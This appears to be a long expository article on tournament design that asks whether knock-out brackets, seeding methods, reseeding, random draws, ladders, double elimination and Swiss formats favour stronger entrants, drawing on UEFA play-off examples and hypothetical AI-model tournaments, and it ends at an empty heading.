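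According to Devriesere and colleagues, Vu and Shoham concluded that a seeding can guarantee the right order only if it varies with the win probabilities. This is of limited use for a tournament of AI models, because organisers who already had good estimates of every win probability would have little reason to hold one. Karpov notes that Vu and Shoham also found that no seeding can both preserve the order and be robust to an entrant dropping out.

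### Giving up balance

An unbalanced bracket can be monotone for any number of entrants. Edwards found all the shapes that allow this. They come from repeating two steps, starting from a two-entrant match or the standard four-entrant bracket. One step replaces the weaker entrant in the two-entrant match with a monotone bracket, whose winner plays seed 1 in the final. The other replaces the fourth seed in the four-entrant bracket in the same way. In all of these brackets, seed 1 plays at most two matches and seed 2 at most three. For eight entrants, nine of the 23 possible shapes can be monotone.

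Giving the best entrants a bye, which lets them skip a round, is not enough by itself to keep the stronger entrant ahead. In one of Edwards's examples, six teams play in two halves of three. Seed 1 waits for the winner of 4 v 5, and seed 2 waits for the winner of 3 v 6. Seeds 1 and 2 always beat seed 6, and every other match is even. Seed 1 must win two even matches, so its chance of the title is 25%. Seed 2 meets seed 6 half the time, so it has a 75% chance of reaching the final and a 37.5% chance of the title.

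An unbalanced bracket also treats equal entrants differently. If every match is a coin toss, an entrant who needs two wins has a 25% chance of the title, while one who needs four has about 6%. Only a balanced bracket then gives everyone the same chance. *Fair elimination-type competitions* (Arlegi Pérez and Dimitrov, 2020) studies monotonicity and equal treatment together. The standard bracket meets both with four entrants, but no bracket with fixed places can do so with eight or more. Equal treatment would require every entrant to win at least three matches for the title, and monotonicity allows seed 1 to need no more than two. Vu and Shoham found the same conflict earlier.

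### Drawing the places at random

Chen and Hwang (1988) proved in *Stronger players win more balanced knockout tournaments* that a balanced bracket is monotone if the organisers assign places at random. The theorem requires only strong stochastic transitivity and holds for any number of rounds.

One way to prove it starts from the fact that a random balanced draw is equivalent to pairing the survivors at random in every round. Take a stronger entrant i and a weaker entrant j, and assume that the theorem already holds for brackets with one round fewer. If i and j meet in the first round, i is at least as likely to go through, and will then do at least as well as j would have done in the same company. If they don't meet, let their opponents be a and b. The draw is equally likely to pair i with a and j with b, or i with b and j with a, so the two pairings can go together. There are then two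 kinds of outcome that matter:

- Both i and j win. They enter a smaller random bracket, where i has at least as good a chance by assumption.
- Only one of them survives. Say that b is also still in. For i to be the survivor, i must beat a and b must beat j. For j to be the survivor, j must beat a and b must beat i. The first combination is at least as likely, since

$$p_{ia}\,p_{bj} \ge p_{ja}\,p_{bi},$$

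and i then has at least as good a chance against the remaining field. The same holds with a and b exchanged.

If both entrants win, the balance of the bracket matters, because in an unbalanced bracket one of them may now need fewer further wins than the other. The stronger entrant survives from a bad place more often than the weaker one would, so when both are still in, the weaker one more often holds the better place. This can be enough to remove the stronger entrant's lead. In 1981, Israel gave an example of an unbalanced knock-out that a stronger player wins less often than a weaker one, even though the places are random. When the number of entrants is not a power of two, organisers usually choose an almost balanced bracket, and *Some Monotone Almost Balanced Knockout Tournament Plans* identifies brackets of this kind that remain monotone under a random draw.

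Israel's anomaly cannot happen under the Bradley–Terry model. Chung and Hwang proved in 1978 that, under this model, a random draw gives a stronger entrant at least as good a chance of the title as a weaker one, whatever the shape of the bracket. *Random Knockout Tournaments* proves that the same holds for the chance of reaching each round, if pairings are redrawn every round. It also proves that the strongest entrant's chance of the title is at least its share of the total strength. In the earlier example with strengths 8, 4, 3 and 1, this guarantees the best model at least a 50% chance, and its actual chance under a random draw is 54.8%.

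Chen and Hwang's theorem and the impossibility results both concern balanced brackets of eight or more entrants. They are compatible because they differ in how entrants get their places in the bracket.

| Bracket | Placement | Win probabilities | Always monotone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, four entrants | Standard, correct seeds | Strong stochastic transitivity | Yes |
| Balanced, eight or more | Any fixed seeding | Bradley–Terry | No |
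| Balanced, any size | Random | Strong stochastic transitivity | Yes |
| Unbalanced | Random | Strong stochastic transitivity | No |
| Any shape | Random | Bradley–Terry | Yes |

A fixed seeding puts seed 5 next to seed 1 every time. A random draw puts every other model there equally often, so the advantage of a good place averages out and the models' chances depend only on strength. In the field with one dominant model, the seven equal models each have a 3.9% chance under a random draw, compared with 2.5% to 4.4% under a fixed seeding.

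The guarantee applies only before the draw. Once the organisers publish the bracket, it may well favour a weaker model. In the four-model example, the second-best model has a 25% chance of the title before the draw and the third-best has 17%, but one draw in three gives the third-best the better chance. An organiser who runs a single knock-out and publishes the result therefore gets little practical protection from the theorem. Random placement is also somewhat less accurate than correct standard seeding, under which the best model would win 61.6% of the time.

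### Equal rules and honest play are not enough

If the seeds come from a preliminary round, a bracket that favours a lower seed can give an entrant a reason to lose. Hegarty, Martinsson and Wedin's *The “No Justice in the Universe” phenomenon* (2018) gives the example of the 2006 Olympic ice-hockey tournament, where Sweden lost its last group match 3–0 to Slovakia, finished third in the group and so met Switzerland in the quarter-final instead of Canada. Sweden won the gold medal, and rumours persisted that it had lost to Slovakia on purpose. Most observers thought Switzerland was the easier opponent although it had finished above Canada, so the seeds probably didn't reflect real strength. But the incentive can exist even when the seeds are right. In an example that Schwenk published in 2000, the second of eight correctly seeded players wins the title more often than the first.

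A tournament can fail to be monotone even if its rules treat everyone alike and nobody can ever gain by losing. Hegarty and colleagues prove that such tournaments exist for any number of players from three upwards. In one of their three-player formats, a random draw picks one player to sit out, and the other two play two matches. If one of them wins both, a coin toss between that player and the one who sat out decides the title. If they win one match each, the coin toss is between the two of them. A player who wins at least one match has an even chance of the title, and a player who loses both has none, so losing never helps.

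Suppose that player 1 always beats player 3, and the other two pairings are even. Player 1 is then at least as good as player 2 against everyone. The title chances depend on who sits out:

| Sits out | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Player 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Player 3 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Average | 37.5% | 41.7% | 20.8% |

When player 2 sits out, player 1 wins both matches, and player 2 gets half the benefit under the rules. When player 1 sits out, half the time players 2 and 3 win one match each, and player 1 then gets nothing. If the two remaining players meet many times instead of twice, and one must win three-quarters of the matches to be the clear winner, the chances for players 1, 2 and 3 approach 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A variant of the rules favours the worst player over the middle one.

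If the rules treat everyone alike and losing never helps, player 2's chance of the title is at most one half, which limits how unfair the format can be. Making player 2 as good as player 1 could not reduce player 2's chance. The two would then have equal chances, which can't be more than one half each. By similar steps, the best of three players always has a chance of at least one third, and the worst has at most one third.

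Nobody is likely to run a tournament this way, but the example shows that a format can have the same rules for everyone and no reward for losing, and still not favour the stronger entrant. Requiring every win to improve a player's chances doesn't fix this. Hegarty and colleagues show that slight changes to the rules can meet that requirement while leaving the title chances almost the same.

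## How football play-off paths punished better teams, and the proposed repair

Every tournament discussed so far has had one bracket and one champion. Some qualifying competitions instead split the field into several small brackets, which football organisers call paths, and give each path's winner the same prize. Even if every path is monotone, a better entrant can have a lower chance of winning it than a weaker entrant in another path. A well-studied example is the play-offs for Euro 2020, the European championship for men's national teams.

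### The Euro 2020 play-offs

UEFA, European football's governing body, had 55 national teams competing for 24 places. Twenty teams qualified through ordinary groups. Another 16 entered the play-offs for the last four places. They were split into four paths of four teams, and one team qualified from each path.

Entry to the play-offs depended on an earlier competition, the 2018–19 Nations League, which had four leagues of four groups each. League A had 12 teams, B had 12, C had 15 and D had 16. UEFA ranked all 55 teams by league, from A to D, with the four group winners at the top of each league. The group winners were therefore ranked 1–4, 13–16, 25–28 and 40–43. Csató (2020), in *Two issues of the UEFA Euro 2020 qualifying play-offs*, refers to teams by these ranks, so team 13 is the best group winner in League B.

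UEFA selected the 16 teams by these rules:

- Each league gets four places, which go to its group winners.
- If a group winner has already qualified for the tournament, the next-best team in its league that hasn't qualified takes its place.
- If a league has too few teams left, the best-ranked remaining teams from the other leagues fill the gaps, but a group winner must not share a path with a higher-ranked team.

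Csató shows that these rules can contradict each other. Suppose 13 of the 16 League D teams qualify directly, leaving only three group winners, teams 40, 41 and 42. The fourth team in their path would then have to come from a higher league, which the last rule forbids. He proposes giving that place to the lowest-ranked team that has not qualified, which is team 39 in his example. This was unlikely because League D contains the weakest teams in Europe, but if it had happened, UEFA would have had to make an arbitrary decision. A football forum user had spotted the same problem in 2017.

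A draw then formed the paths. Any league with four or more teams in the play-offs had to have a path with four of them, and no group winner could be in a path with a team from a higher league. The remaining teams filled the other paths. Each path used the standard four-entrant bracket, with the better-ranked team at home in each semi-final, so it kept its four teams in the right order if the ranking was right. The rules did much less to keep teams in order across paths.

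### What makes one path harder than another

Csató compares paths by their opponents. He sorts the teams into eight levels, with the group winners of League A at the top, then the rest of League A, then the group winners of League B, and so on. Teams on the same level count as equally strong. To compare the paths of teams i and j, list each team's three opponents from best-ranked to worst. Team i has the more difficult path if either of these holds:

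- every opponent of i is at least as strong as j's opponent in the same position, and at least one is stronger;
- i's top opponent is stronger than j's top opponent.

The one exception is for home advantage. Team i's path does not count as more difficult if i plays its semi-final at home and j plays away.

The test based on the top opponent makes sense if the better team nearly always wins, because a team must then beat its strongest opponent in the final. But the full definition gives only a partial order, so for some pairs of paths, neither counts as more difficult. For example, two teams may have equally strong top opponents, while one has the stronger second opponent and the other has the stronger third.

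Csató calls the rules unfair if they can give a group winner a harder path than a team from the same league that didn't win its group. "Better" here means better results in the Nations League, which are only a proxy for strength. A team's league was also a rough guide to its strength. In December 2017, before the Nations League began, Serbia was in League C despite having a higher Elo rating than ten of the twelve teams in League B.

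### Team 13 and team 17

UEFA itself published an unfair example. A media briefing in 2017 explained the rules with three scenarios, and in one of them all of League A had qualified directly. Path A therefore had to take leftover teams from Leagues B and C. Csató compares two of the League B teams:

| Opponent | Team 13, a group winner | Team 17, not a group winner |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 20 (League B) | 23 (League B) |
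| Second | 21 (League B) | 29 (League C) |
| Third | 24 (League B) | 30 (League C) |

None of these six opponents won its group. Each team's top opponent is on the same level, but team 13's other two opponents are both stronger than team 17's. Both teams play their semi-final at home. Team 13 therefore has the harder path, although it did better in the Nations League.

The definition doesn't say how much this costs team 13. For illustration, suppose that team 13 is 30 Elo points stronger than every other League B team, that those teams are equal, and that the League C teams are 100 points weaker than them. On neutral ground, team 13 wins each of its matches with probability 0.543. Team 17 beats a League C team with probability 0.640 and has an even chance against team 23. Their chances of qualifying are

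$$\begin{aligned}
W_{13} &= 0.543^2 = 0.295\\
W_{17} &= 0.640\,(0.640 \times 0.5 + 0.360 \times 0.640) = 0.352
\end{aligned}$$

Team 13 would have to be about 66 points stronger than the other League B teams to have the same chance as team 17.

Csató concedes that such cases may be unlikely, and doesn't estimate their probability. But in UEFA's scenario, the unfair result is likely. Six League B teams are in the play-offs. Four go into Path B, and the other two go into Path A with two League C teams. Those League C teams are always non-winners, because League C group winners cannot join Path A. Team 13 therefore has a harder path than the two League B non-winners in Path A whenever it lands in Path B. If all six teams are equally likely to be drawn into Path B, this happens two times in three.

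The real draw, in November 2019, could not have been unfair in this way. League B had four teams left, which formed their own path, and so did the four group winners of League D, where no team had qualified directly. League A had only Iceland left. The three League C group winners, Scotland, Norway and Serbia, were not allowed to join Iceland, so only teams that hadn't won their groups could. According to UEFA's list of paths, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania joined Iceland, and Israel joined the three League C group winners.

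### Exchanging the two teams

Csató proposes that a group winner swap places with a non-winner from its own league if the winner has the more difficult path. In UEFA's scenario, team 13 moves to Path A and team 17 to Path B. With the Elo ratings assumed above, team 13's chance of qualifying rises from 29.5% to 40.2%, and team 17's falls from 35.2% to 25%.

The swap can't break UEFA's rules. Both teams come from the same league, so each path keeps the same number of teams from each league. The swap also can't put a group winner in a path with a team from a higher league, because that team would be stronger than any opponent in the group winner's old path, and the new path would then not be the easier one.

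Csató argues that repeated swaps can always reach a fair formation. In each step, a group winner with one of the hardest sets of opponents swaps places with a non-winner that has one of the easiest. The group winner gets easier opponents, and any group winners left in its old path now face a non-winner instead, so their path gets easier too. He reasons that the procedure must end because the number of teams is finite.

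One swap is usually enough, but some cases need two. Suppose Path B contains the four group winners 13, 14, 15 and 16, and Path A contains teams 17, 18, 19 and 29. Swapping 13 with 17 still leaves team 14 with a harder path than team 18. After 14 and 18 also swap, team 15 faces one group winner and two non-winners from League B, and team 19 faces two League B group winners and a League C team. Neither path is harder than the other under the definition, so the procedure stops. Csató conjectures that two swaps are always enough.

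The test based on the top opponent can lead to a bad swap, however. In another of his examples, group winners 13 and 14 share Path A with two League C non-winners, 29 and 30, while Path B has four League B non-winners, 19, 21, 23 and 24. Csató counts team 14's path as more difficult than team 19's because its top opponent is a group winner, and he swaps teams 14 and 19. Now give both group winners the 30-point advantage and keep the other ratings as before:

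| Team | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (group winner) | 37.8% | 40.2% |
| 14 (group winner) | 37.8% | 29.5% |
| 19 (not a group winner) | 25.0% | 33.0% |

Before the swap, both group winners had a better chance than any non-winner. Afterwards, team 19 has a better chance than team 14, so the repair creates the kind of reversal it was meant to remove. Team 14 was better off with one strong opponent and two weak ones than with three of middling strength. Team 19 still has the better chance if the home side in each semi-final gets an extra 100 points. Csató accepts that this part of the definition is less obvious and that organisers could leave it out.

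The test that compares opponents position by position is safer, but it can also fail, because a weaker set of opponents can make a path harder. Suppose a finalist has a Bradley–Terry strength of 2, and its opponent will be the winner of a match between teams of strength 4 and 1. Its chance of winning the final is 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 40%. If a team that cannot win replaces the team of strength 1, the chance falls to 33%, because the team of strength 4 now always reaches the final.

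Devriesere and colleagues describe the exchange in terms of envy. If a group winner envies the place of a non-winner from its league, the envy is justified, and the group winner can ask to swap. Team 14 in the table would have no reason to ask. Csató similarly suggests that the group winner could judge which path is harder. Leaving the choice to the team avoids the bad swap without requiring organisers to calculate probabilities, but it relies on teams judging their own chances well.

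### A guaranteed place for the weakest league

The exchange can't correct differences between leagues, which were a larger problem at Euro 2020. The four League D group winners normally played only each other, for one guaranteed place. UEFA intended this because it wanted a wider range of countries in the tournament. *Fair tournament design* (Csató, 2021) simulated the entire qualification process a million times using Elo ratings to measure the effect.

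A team near the bottom of League C would have been better off near the top of League D. It had little chance of qualifying directly from either league, but in League D it was much more likely to win its Nations League group and enter the weakest path. For Lithuania, the lowest-ranked team in League C, starting one place lower, in League D, would have made qualification about seven times as likely. The advantage remained substantial when Csató assumed matches were less predictable. It also appeared with evenly spaced artificial ratings, so it didn't depend on the particular teams.

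Lithuania missed the lower place because it had beaten Malta 2–0 in 2016. The ranking that assigned teams to leagues used results from earlier competitions, and a 2–2 draw in that match, with every other result unchanged, would have put Lithuania in League D.

Csató tested two other ways of forming the paths. One divides the 16 play-off teams at random. The other ranks them, splits them into four pots of four, and draws one team from each pot into every path.

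| How the paths are formed | Lithuania's chance if ranked 40th, relative to 39th |
|---|---|
| UEFA's rules | 7.14 times |
| Random | 1.34 times |
| Seeded by pots | 1.09 times |

Seeding by pots nearly removes the advantage because the League D teams must first play the four best teams in the play-offs. It also takes away the place UEFA had reserved for them.

### What UEFA did next

According to Devriesere and colleagues, the European play-offs for the 2022 World Cup and Euro 2024 had the same theoretical flaw. The Euro 2024 rules again formed paths by league. The outcome of the draw was still fair by Csató's definition, because the two League B group winners, Israel and Bosnia and Herzegovina, avoided the path with two League A teams.

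For the 2022 World Cup, UEFA seeded six of the twelve play-off teams to play at home in the semi-finals and formed three paths almost entirely by lot. Portugal, the top seed, landed in a path with seeds 3, 7 and 9. Sweden, the fifth seed, got seeds 4 and 8 and the Czech Republic, the lower-ranked of two teams that had entered through the Nations League. The position-by-position test, applied to individual seeds instead of levels, gives Portugal the harder path, though Portugal still qualified. As with a single random bracket, the two teams had the same odds before the draw but did not get equally hard paths.

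The play-offs for the 2026 World Cup were much closer to Csató's seeded version. UEFA's *European play-off draw for the 2026 FIFA World Cup* sets out four pots of four teams. Every path took one team from each pot, with Pot 1 playing Pot 4 and Pot 2 playing Pot 3. If the pots are treated as levels, no team can have a harder path than a team from a lower pot.

Differences within a pot could still have mattered. Csató, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *On the non-uniformity of the 2026 FIFA World Cup draw*, list the world rankings of the teams in each path:

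| Path | World rankings of the four teams |
|---|---|
| A | 12, 32, 69, 71 |
| B | 28, 31, 43, 63 |
| C | 25, 45, 47, 80 |
| D | 21, 44, 59, 65 |

Under the position-by-position test, no team in these paths had a harder set of opponents than a lower-ranked team in another path. The top-opponent test still finds differences. For example, Italy, ranked 12th, had a stronger top opponent than Turkey, ranked 25th.

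The pots were a weaker point because UEFA used the world ranking to place the twelve group runners-up in Pots 1 to 3, but put the four teams from the Nations League in Pot 4 whatever their ranking. One of those four, Sweden, was ranked 43rd, above two teams in Pot 2 and every team in Pot 3. It still had to open away against a team from Pot 1, while Kosovo, ranked 80th, opened against a team from Pot 2. Sweden won both its matches and qualified, despite a worse starting place than its ranking justified.

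### A hypothetical tournament with paths by category

Suppose the organisers of an AI tournament want the final to be between one closed model and one open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. They put four closed models in one half of the bracket and four open-weight models in the other. The closed models all have a Bradley–Terry strength of 4, the best open-weight model has 3, and the other three have 1. Each closed model wins the title 17% of the time, while the best open-weight model wins it 24% of the time, even though any closed model would beat it in 57% of their matches. Swapping models within a category can't fix this, because the difference is between the categories. If all eight places were drawn at random, each closed model would have a better chance of the title before the draw than the best open-weight model, but the organisers could no longer be sure of an open-weight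 finalist.

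## Changes to a bracket that restore the order

Csató's exchange moves teams between separate play-off paths. In a single bracket, organisers can re-pair the remaining entrants after each round, shuffle some of the places, let strong entrants pick their opponents, give the best entrants fewer matches, or eliminate entrants only after a second loss. Most of these changes help in the examples so far, but very few guarantee the right order for every set of entrants.

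### Reseeding after every round

In a fixed bracket, an entrant that causes an upset takes the place of the one it beat. Fried blames most of the trouble on this rule. If seed 6 beats seed 3, it inherits seed 3's easier path, while a seed 5 that beats seed 4 is due to meet seed 1 next. In 1982, Hwang proposed the remedy now called reseeding. After each round, the organisers pair the highest remaining seed with the lowest, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on.

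Take the field in which seed 1 beats everyone 90% of the time and the other seven are even. Under the standard bracket, seeds 6 and 7 had a better chance of the title than seeds 4 and 5. With reseeding the first round is the same, but seed 6's semi-final now depends on the other results. Suppose that seeds 1 and 6 have both won:

- If seed 2 has also won, seed 6 is the lowest seed left and must play seed 1. Its chance of winning both remaining matches is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.
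- If seed 7 has beaten seed 2, seed 7 plays seed 1 instead. Seed 6 has an even semi-final and then a 14% chance in the final, which makes 0.07.

If seed 1 has lost, both remaining matches are even and the chance is 0.25. Seed 5 is the lowest seed left only if seeds 2 and 3 both win, which happens a quarter of the time. So

$$\begin{aligned}
W_6 &= 0.5\,[0.9\,(0.5\times0.05+0.5\times0.07)+0.1\times0.25] = 0.0395\\
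W_5 &= 0.5\,[0.9\,(0.25\times0.05+0.75\times0.07)+0.1\times0.25] = 0.0418
\end{aligned}$$

Reseeding puts the title chances of seeds 1 to 8 back in order, at 72.9%, 4.4%, 4.4%, 4.2%, 4.2%, 4.0%, 3.5% and 2.5%. In the field of five strong entrants and three weak ones, it also puts seed 1 back ahead of seed 2, by 24.5% to 22.9%.

Reseeding does not make every balanced knock-out monotone. Hwang published a proof that it does, but Fried showed in 2024 that the proof is wrong. Even with correct seeds, a reseeded knock-out is guaranteed to be monotone only if no round has more than two matches and no more than two rounds in a row have two matches. This condition excludes every balanced knock-out with eight or more entrants. With four entrants, reseeding changes nothing because only the final remains after the first round.

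Reseeding can also create the fault, as in this field of eight. Seeds 1 and 2 have a 90% chance of beating each of seeds 3 to 7, seed 3 has the same chance against seeds 6 and 7, seed 8 always loses, and all other matches are even. With reseeding, seed 7 wins the title 0.32% of the time and seed 6 only 0.20%, although they are equally strong and win equally often in the standard bracket. As before, a very small advantage for seed 6 would not close the gap. To win, seed 7 has to beat seeds 2 and 1 in its first two matches, and then meets a weaker finalist. Seed 6 has to start by beating seed 3, which usually leaves both seed 1 and seed 2 still to beat.

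The failure is small and concerns entrants who hardly ever win. Fried leaves open whether reseeded knock-outs are in some sense closer to monotone than fixed ones. But reseeding can make a knock-out with byes monotone, as it does when there are six teams and the top two get byes. The same format with a fixed bracket is not monotone. The National Football League used the reseeded version in each conference until it added a seventh team, after which the format was no longer guaranteed to be monotone.

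Reseeding is more practical for software than for sport, where teams and spectators can't make travel plans until the round is over and fans can't fill in the whole bracket beforehand. With software, the organisers only have to wait for the slowest match of a round before starting the next. A more serious limitation is that reseeding relies on the seeds in every round. It wouldn't help in the four-model example, where a wrong ranking had already put the two best models together in the first round.

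### Shuffling the seeds, or spacing them evenly

In 2000, Schwenk proposed three conditions for a fair knock-out. Delayed confrontation means no two of the top 2<sup>k</sup> seeds meet until at most 2<sup>k</sup> entrants are left. Sincerity rewarded means a higher seed never gets a harder schedule than a lower one, so nobody has a reason to seek a worse seed. Favouritism minimised means the schedule helps particular seeds as little as possible. Standard seeding fails the second condition, and Karpov notes that only a method with some randomness can meet all three.

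In Schwenk's method, cohort randomised seeding, the organisers start from the standard bracket and shuffle the seeds within groups. With eight entrants, seeds 1 and 2 keep their places, seeds 3 and 4 swap half the time, and seeds 5 to 8 draw lots for the remaining four places. Professional men's tennis uses a similar method, partly because its rankings change slowly and standard seeding would produce the same first-round matches at every tournament.

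Karpov's equal gap seeding uses no lottery and gives every first-round match the same difference in rank, so the eight-entrant bracket is (((1,5),(3,7)),((2,6),(4,8))). The top four still can't meet before the semi-finals. Karpov knew of only one use, in the second half of a two-part croquet format. According to Devriesere and colleagues, equal gap seeding is the only seeding that maximises the chance of the strongest entrant winning, the strongest two reaching the final, and so on, under the assumptions of Karpov's paper.

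In the field with one dominant entrant, the methods give these title chances in per cent:

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.9 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Reseeding | 72.9 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Cohort randomised | 72.9 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Equal gap | 72.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

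Cohort randomised seeding restores the order here, but Fried proved that it too can fail with eight entrants. Suppose the top four seeds are even with each other and each have an 88% chance against seeds 6, 7 and 8. Seed 5 is even with every other entrant except seed 1, which has an 88% chance of beating it. Seed 3 is then 0.04 percentage points more likely than seed 2 to win the title. An organiser could accept a gap that small. The larger drawback is that the protection ends once the organisers publish the bracket, as it does with any random draw.

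Equal gap seeding makes the order worse in this field, because seed 8 gets a better chance than seeds 3, 5 and 7. In a field of five strong entrants and three weak ones, it also hurts the top seed, which has to open against another strong entrant. The top seed then wins the title 15% of the time, compared with 21% under standard seeding. So Karpov's optimality result doesn't carry over to Bradley–Terry fields in general. Equal gap seeding does produce closer early matches, which benefits spectators.

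### Letting the top entrants choose

In *Choose your opponent*, Guyon (2022) proposes replacing the predetermined bracket in tournaments that begin with a group stage. The best-placed team to advance picks its next opponent, then the best-placed team still without a match picks, and so on until every team has a match. The main purpose is to stop teams from losing on purpose in the group stage, since a higher place brings more choice. The Austrian ice hockey league has let its top three teams choose their opponents since 2012–13.

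Choosing an opponent well takes more than picking the weakest one. *Opponent choice in tournaments* (Hall and Liu, 2024) gives an example with four players in which player 1 always beats players 2 and 3 but always loses to player 4. Player 3 always beats player 4, and player 2 loses to both 3 and 4. A standard bracket would match player 1 with player 4 and knock player 1 out. If player 1 chooses player 2 instead, player 3 eliminates player 4 and player 1 wins the title. If player 1 chooses player 3, player 4 beats player 2 and then beats player 1 in the final.

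Hall and Liu tested the method on data from 2,215 men's tennis tournaments between 1991 and 2017. They pooled 6,195 late-round matches between players seeded 1 to 16 to estimate how often each seed beats every other seed. For example, seed 1 won 97 of its 177 matches against seed 2. They then calculated title chances from the quarter-finals on, assuming that every player knows all the win probabilities and chooses optimally. In one version, the order of choice stays fixed. In the other, a player who beats a higher-ranked opponent inherits that opponent's rank.

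| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bracket | 31.2 | 18.5 | 14.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Choice, fixed ranks | 34.4 | 20.3 | 14.1 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| Choice, inherited ranks | 33.9 | 20.2 | 13.9 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 5.5 |

Letting high seeds choose their opponents gives the top seed about three percentage points more, but it worsens the order lower down. With fixed ranks, seed 8 has a better chance than seeds 4 to 7. The top three seeds choose seeds 7, 4 and 6, which leaves seed 5 to play seed 8, and seed 5 won only a third of those matches. This may be due to the small sample, or seed 5 may not be stronger than seed 8. But in simulations where Hall and Liu controlled how far the win probabilities departed from a regular order, choice again preserved the ranking no better than the bracket did, and slightly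 worse when the departures were large.

Opponent choice therefore mainly protects the top entrants from a single awkward opponent. AI models may need that protection, since some TextCraft results went against the general order. However, someone would have to choose for the model, and the optimal choice requires knowing every win probability. Hall and Liu found that rough estimates still give the top player part of the benefit.

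### Ladders

A ladder, which Devriesere and colleagues call a caterpillar, is the most unbalanced bracket possible. The two lowest seeds play, the winner meets the next seed up, and so on until the last survivor meets seed 1 in the final. If the seeds are correct, a ladder is monotone for any number of entrants. For any two adjacent seeds, the lower has at most an even chance of beating the higher, while the higher has at least an even chance of winning its first match. After that, either would face the same opponents, and the higher seed does at least as well against each of them.

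This certainty comes from openly favouring the higher seeds. In the field with one dominant entrant, seed 1 plays a single match and wins the title 90% of the time. Seed 2 has a 5% chance, seed 3 has 2.5%, and the last two have 0.16% each. If all eight entrants were even, seed 1 would still have a 50% chance and seeds 7 and 8 less than 1% each. Seeding mistakes therefore matter a lot. If the organisers mistakenly seeded the dominant entrant last, it would have to win seven matches in a row, and its chance would fall to 48%.

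College basketball leagues sometimes accept such an imbalance as a reward for the regular season. In one 2023 women's tournament that Fried describes, two teams needed two wins for the title and four others needed five. A benchmark has no regular season to reward, only seeds that estimate each model's strength, and a ladder would largely reproduce that estimate.

A ladder takes the same number of matches as any other single-elimination bracket, because each match removes one entrant, but it takes many more rounds. Less extreme monotone shapes need slightly fewer rounds, though Fried calculates that the shortest for 16 entrants still needs ten, compared with four for a balanced bracket. An organiser who only wants the best entrant to win can use a balanced bracket. Horen and Riezman found eight brackets for eight entrants that can maximise the best entrant's chance of winning. All eight give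 seed 1 an opening match against seed 7 or 8 and put seeds 2, 3 and 4 in the other half.

### A second chance

In double elimination, an entrant is out after two losses. Entrants that lose in the main bracket move to a second bracket. The winner of the second bracket then plays the unbeaten winner of the main bracket and has to beat it twice to win the tournament. With n entrants, this takes 2n − 2 or 2n − 1 matches, about twice as many as a knock-out.

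This repairs the four-model example even with the bad bracket. The models have strengths 8, 4, 3 and 1, and the draw is ((A,B),(C,D)). Working through the possible results gives

| Format | A | B | C | D | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single elimination | 51.2% | 21.0% | 24.4% | 3.5% | 3 |
| Best-of-five matches | 69.8% | 13.9% | 16.1% | 0.2% | 9–15 |
| Double elimination | 63.0% | 19.6% | 16.3% | 1.1% | 6–7 |

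Double elimination puts B ahead of C again, with about half the games that best-of-five matches take. Longer matches made B's early loss to A more certain, whereas double elimination lets B keep playing after that loss. It also resolves Lewis Carroll's complaint about second prizes. If the better player always wins, the second-best loses only to the best, so it finishes second whatever the draw. In larger fields, third place can still go to the wrong entrant.

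Double elimination doesn't always restore the order. In the earlier field of three even entrants and a fourth who always loses, if the third seed opens against the fourth, single elimination gives the third seed a 50% chance of the title and each of the top two seeds 25%. Double elimination narrows these chances to 44% and 28%, but the third seed is still more likely to win than either of the top two.

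### The same number of matches

Since extra matches improve almost any format, a fair comparison has to give each format the same number. Sziklai and colleagues did this for 32 entrants, simulating each format a million times under six sets of win probabilities. Three sets were artificial, and three came from the Elo ratings of chess players, football clubs and tennis players. Their knock-out includes extra matches for eliminated entrants, which bring its total to 80, the same as five Swiss rounds.

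The Swiss system ranked the full field more accurately than the knock-out under all six sets. How often it does better in a single event depends on how unequal the entrants are. The five-round Swiss produced fewer inversions than the knock-out in 56% of chess tournaments, 67% in football and 71% in tennis, and in 94% under the artificial set with the largest differences. It also beat formats with a group stage that used the same number of matches. An entrant that loses early in a Swiss loses some points, but it then faces easier opponents and can still move back up the ranking.

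The Swiss has much less of an advantage when the goal is only to find the winner. The knock-out was competitive with it, and so was draw and process, a form of double elimination in which everyone plays two knock-outs with different draws. Playing three games per match tripled the number of games in the knock-out but reduced inversions by less than 8%. Draw and process did better with two-thirds as many games.

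Seeding helped surprisingly little. It improved accuracy by up to 10% when the organisers knew the true order, but by at most 3% when their information contained realistic errors. Sziklai and colleagues estimated the size of those errors from 900 performances at six chess tournaments, comparing each player's rating beforehand with how well they played.

Older simulations rated the Swiss lower. Appleton (1995) found that it didn't do well at making the best player win, and that draw and process seemed better. Dinh and colleagues (2020) also rated it poorly, in a comparison of formats for eight players. Several differences could explain this:

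- Appleton counted only how often the best player won, which is where the Swiss has least to offer.
- Appleton used fields of eight or 16. Results for small fields don't always carry over, and best-of-three matches, for example, helped the best player much more with eight entrants than with 32.
- Earlier studies mostly compared formats as organisers run them, not at equal cost. A three-round Swiss with eight entrants has 12 matches and a round robin has 28.
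- Nearly every study uses its own formula for win probabilities, as Devriesere and colleagues point out.

For ranking all the models with a fixed number of matches, the newer result seems the better guide, though its win probabilities contain no loops. It also measures only accuracy and doesn't prove that a Swiss tournament is monotone.

Adding a knock-out stage to a longer competition can make the strongest team less likely to win. Devriesere and colleagues cite a study of the Czech ice hockey league, where play-offs after a double round robin cut the strongest team's average chance of the title from 48% to 39%. Leagues accept this because play-offs are exciting.

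### What software makes cheaper

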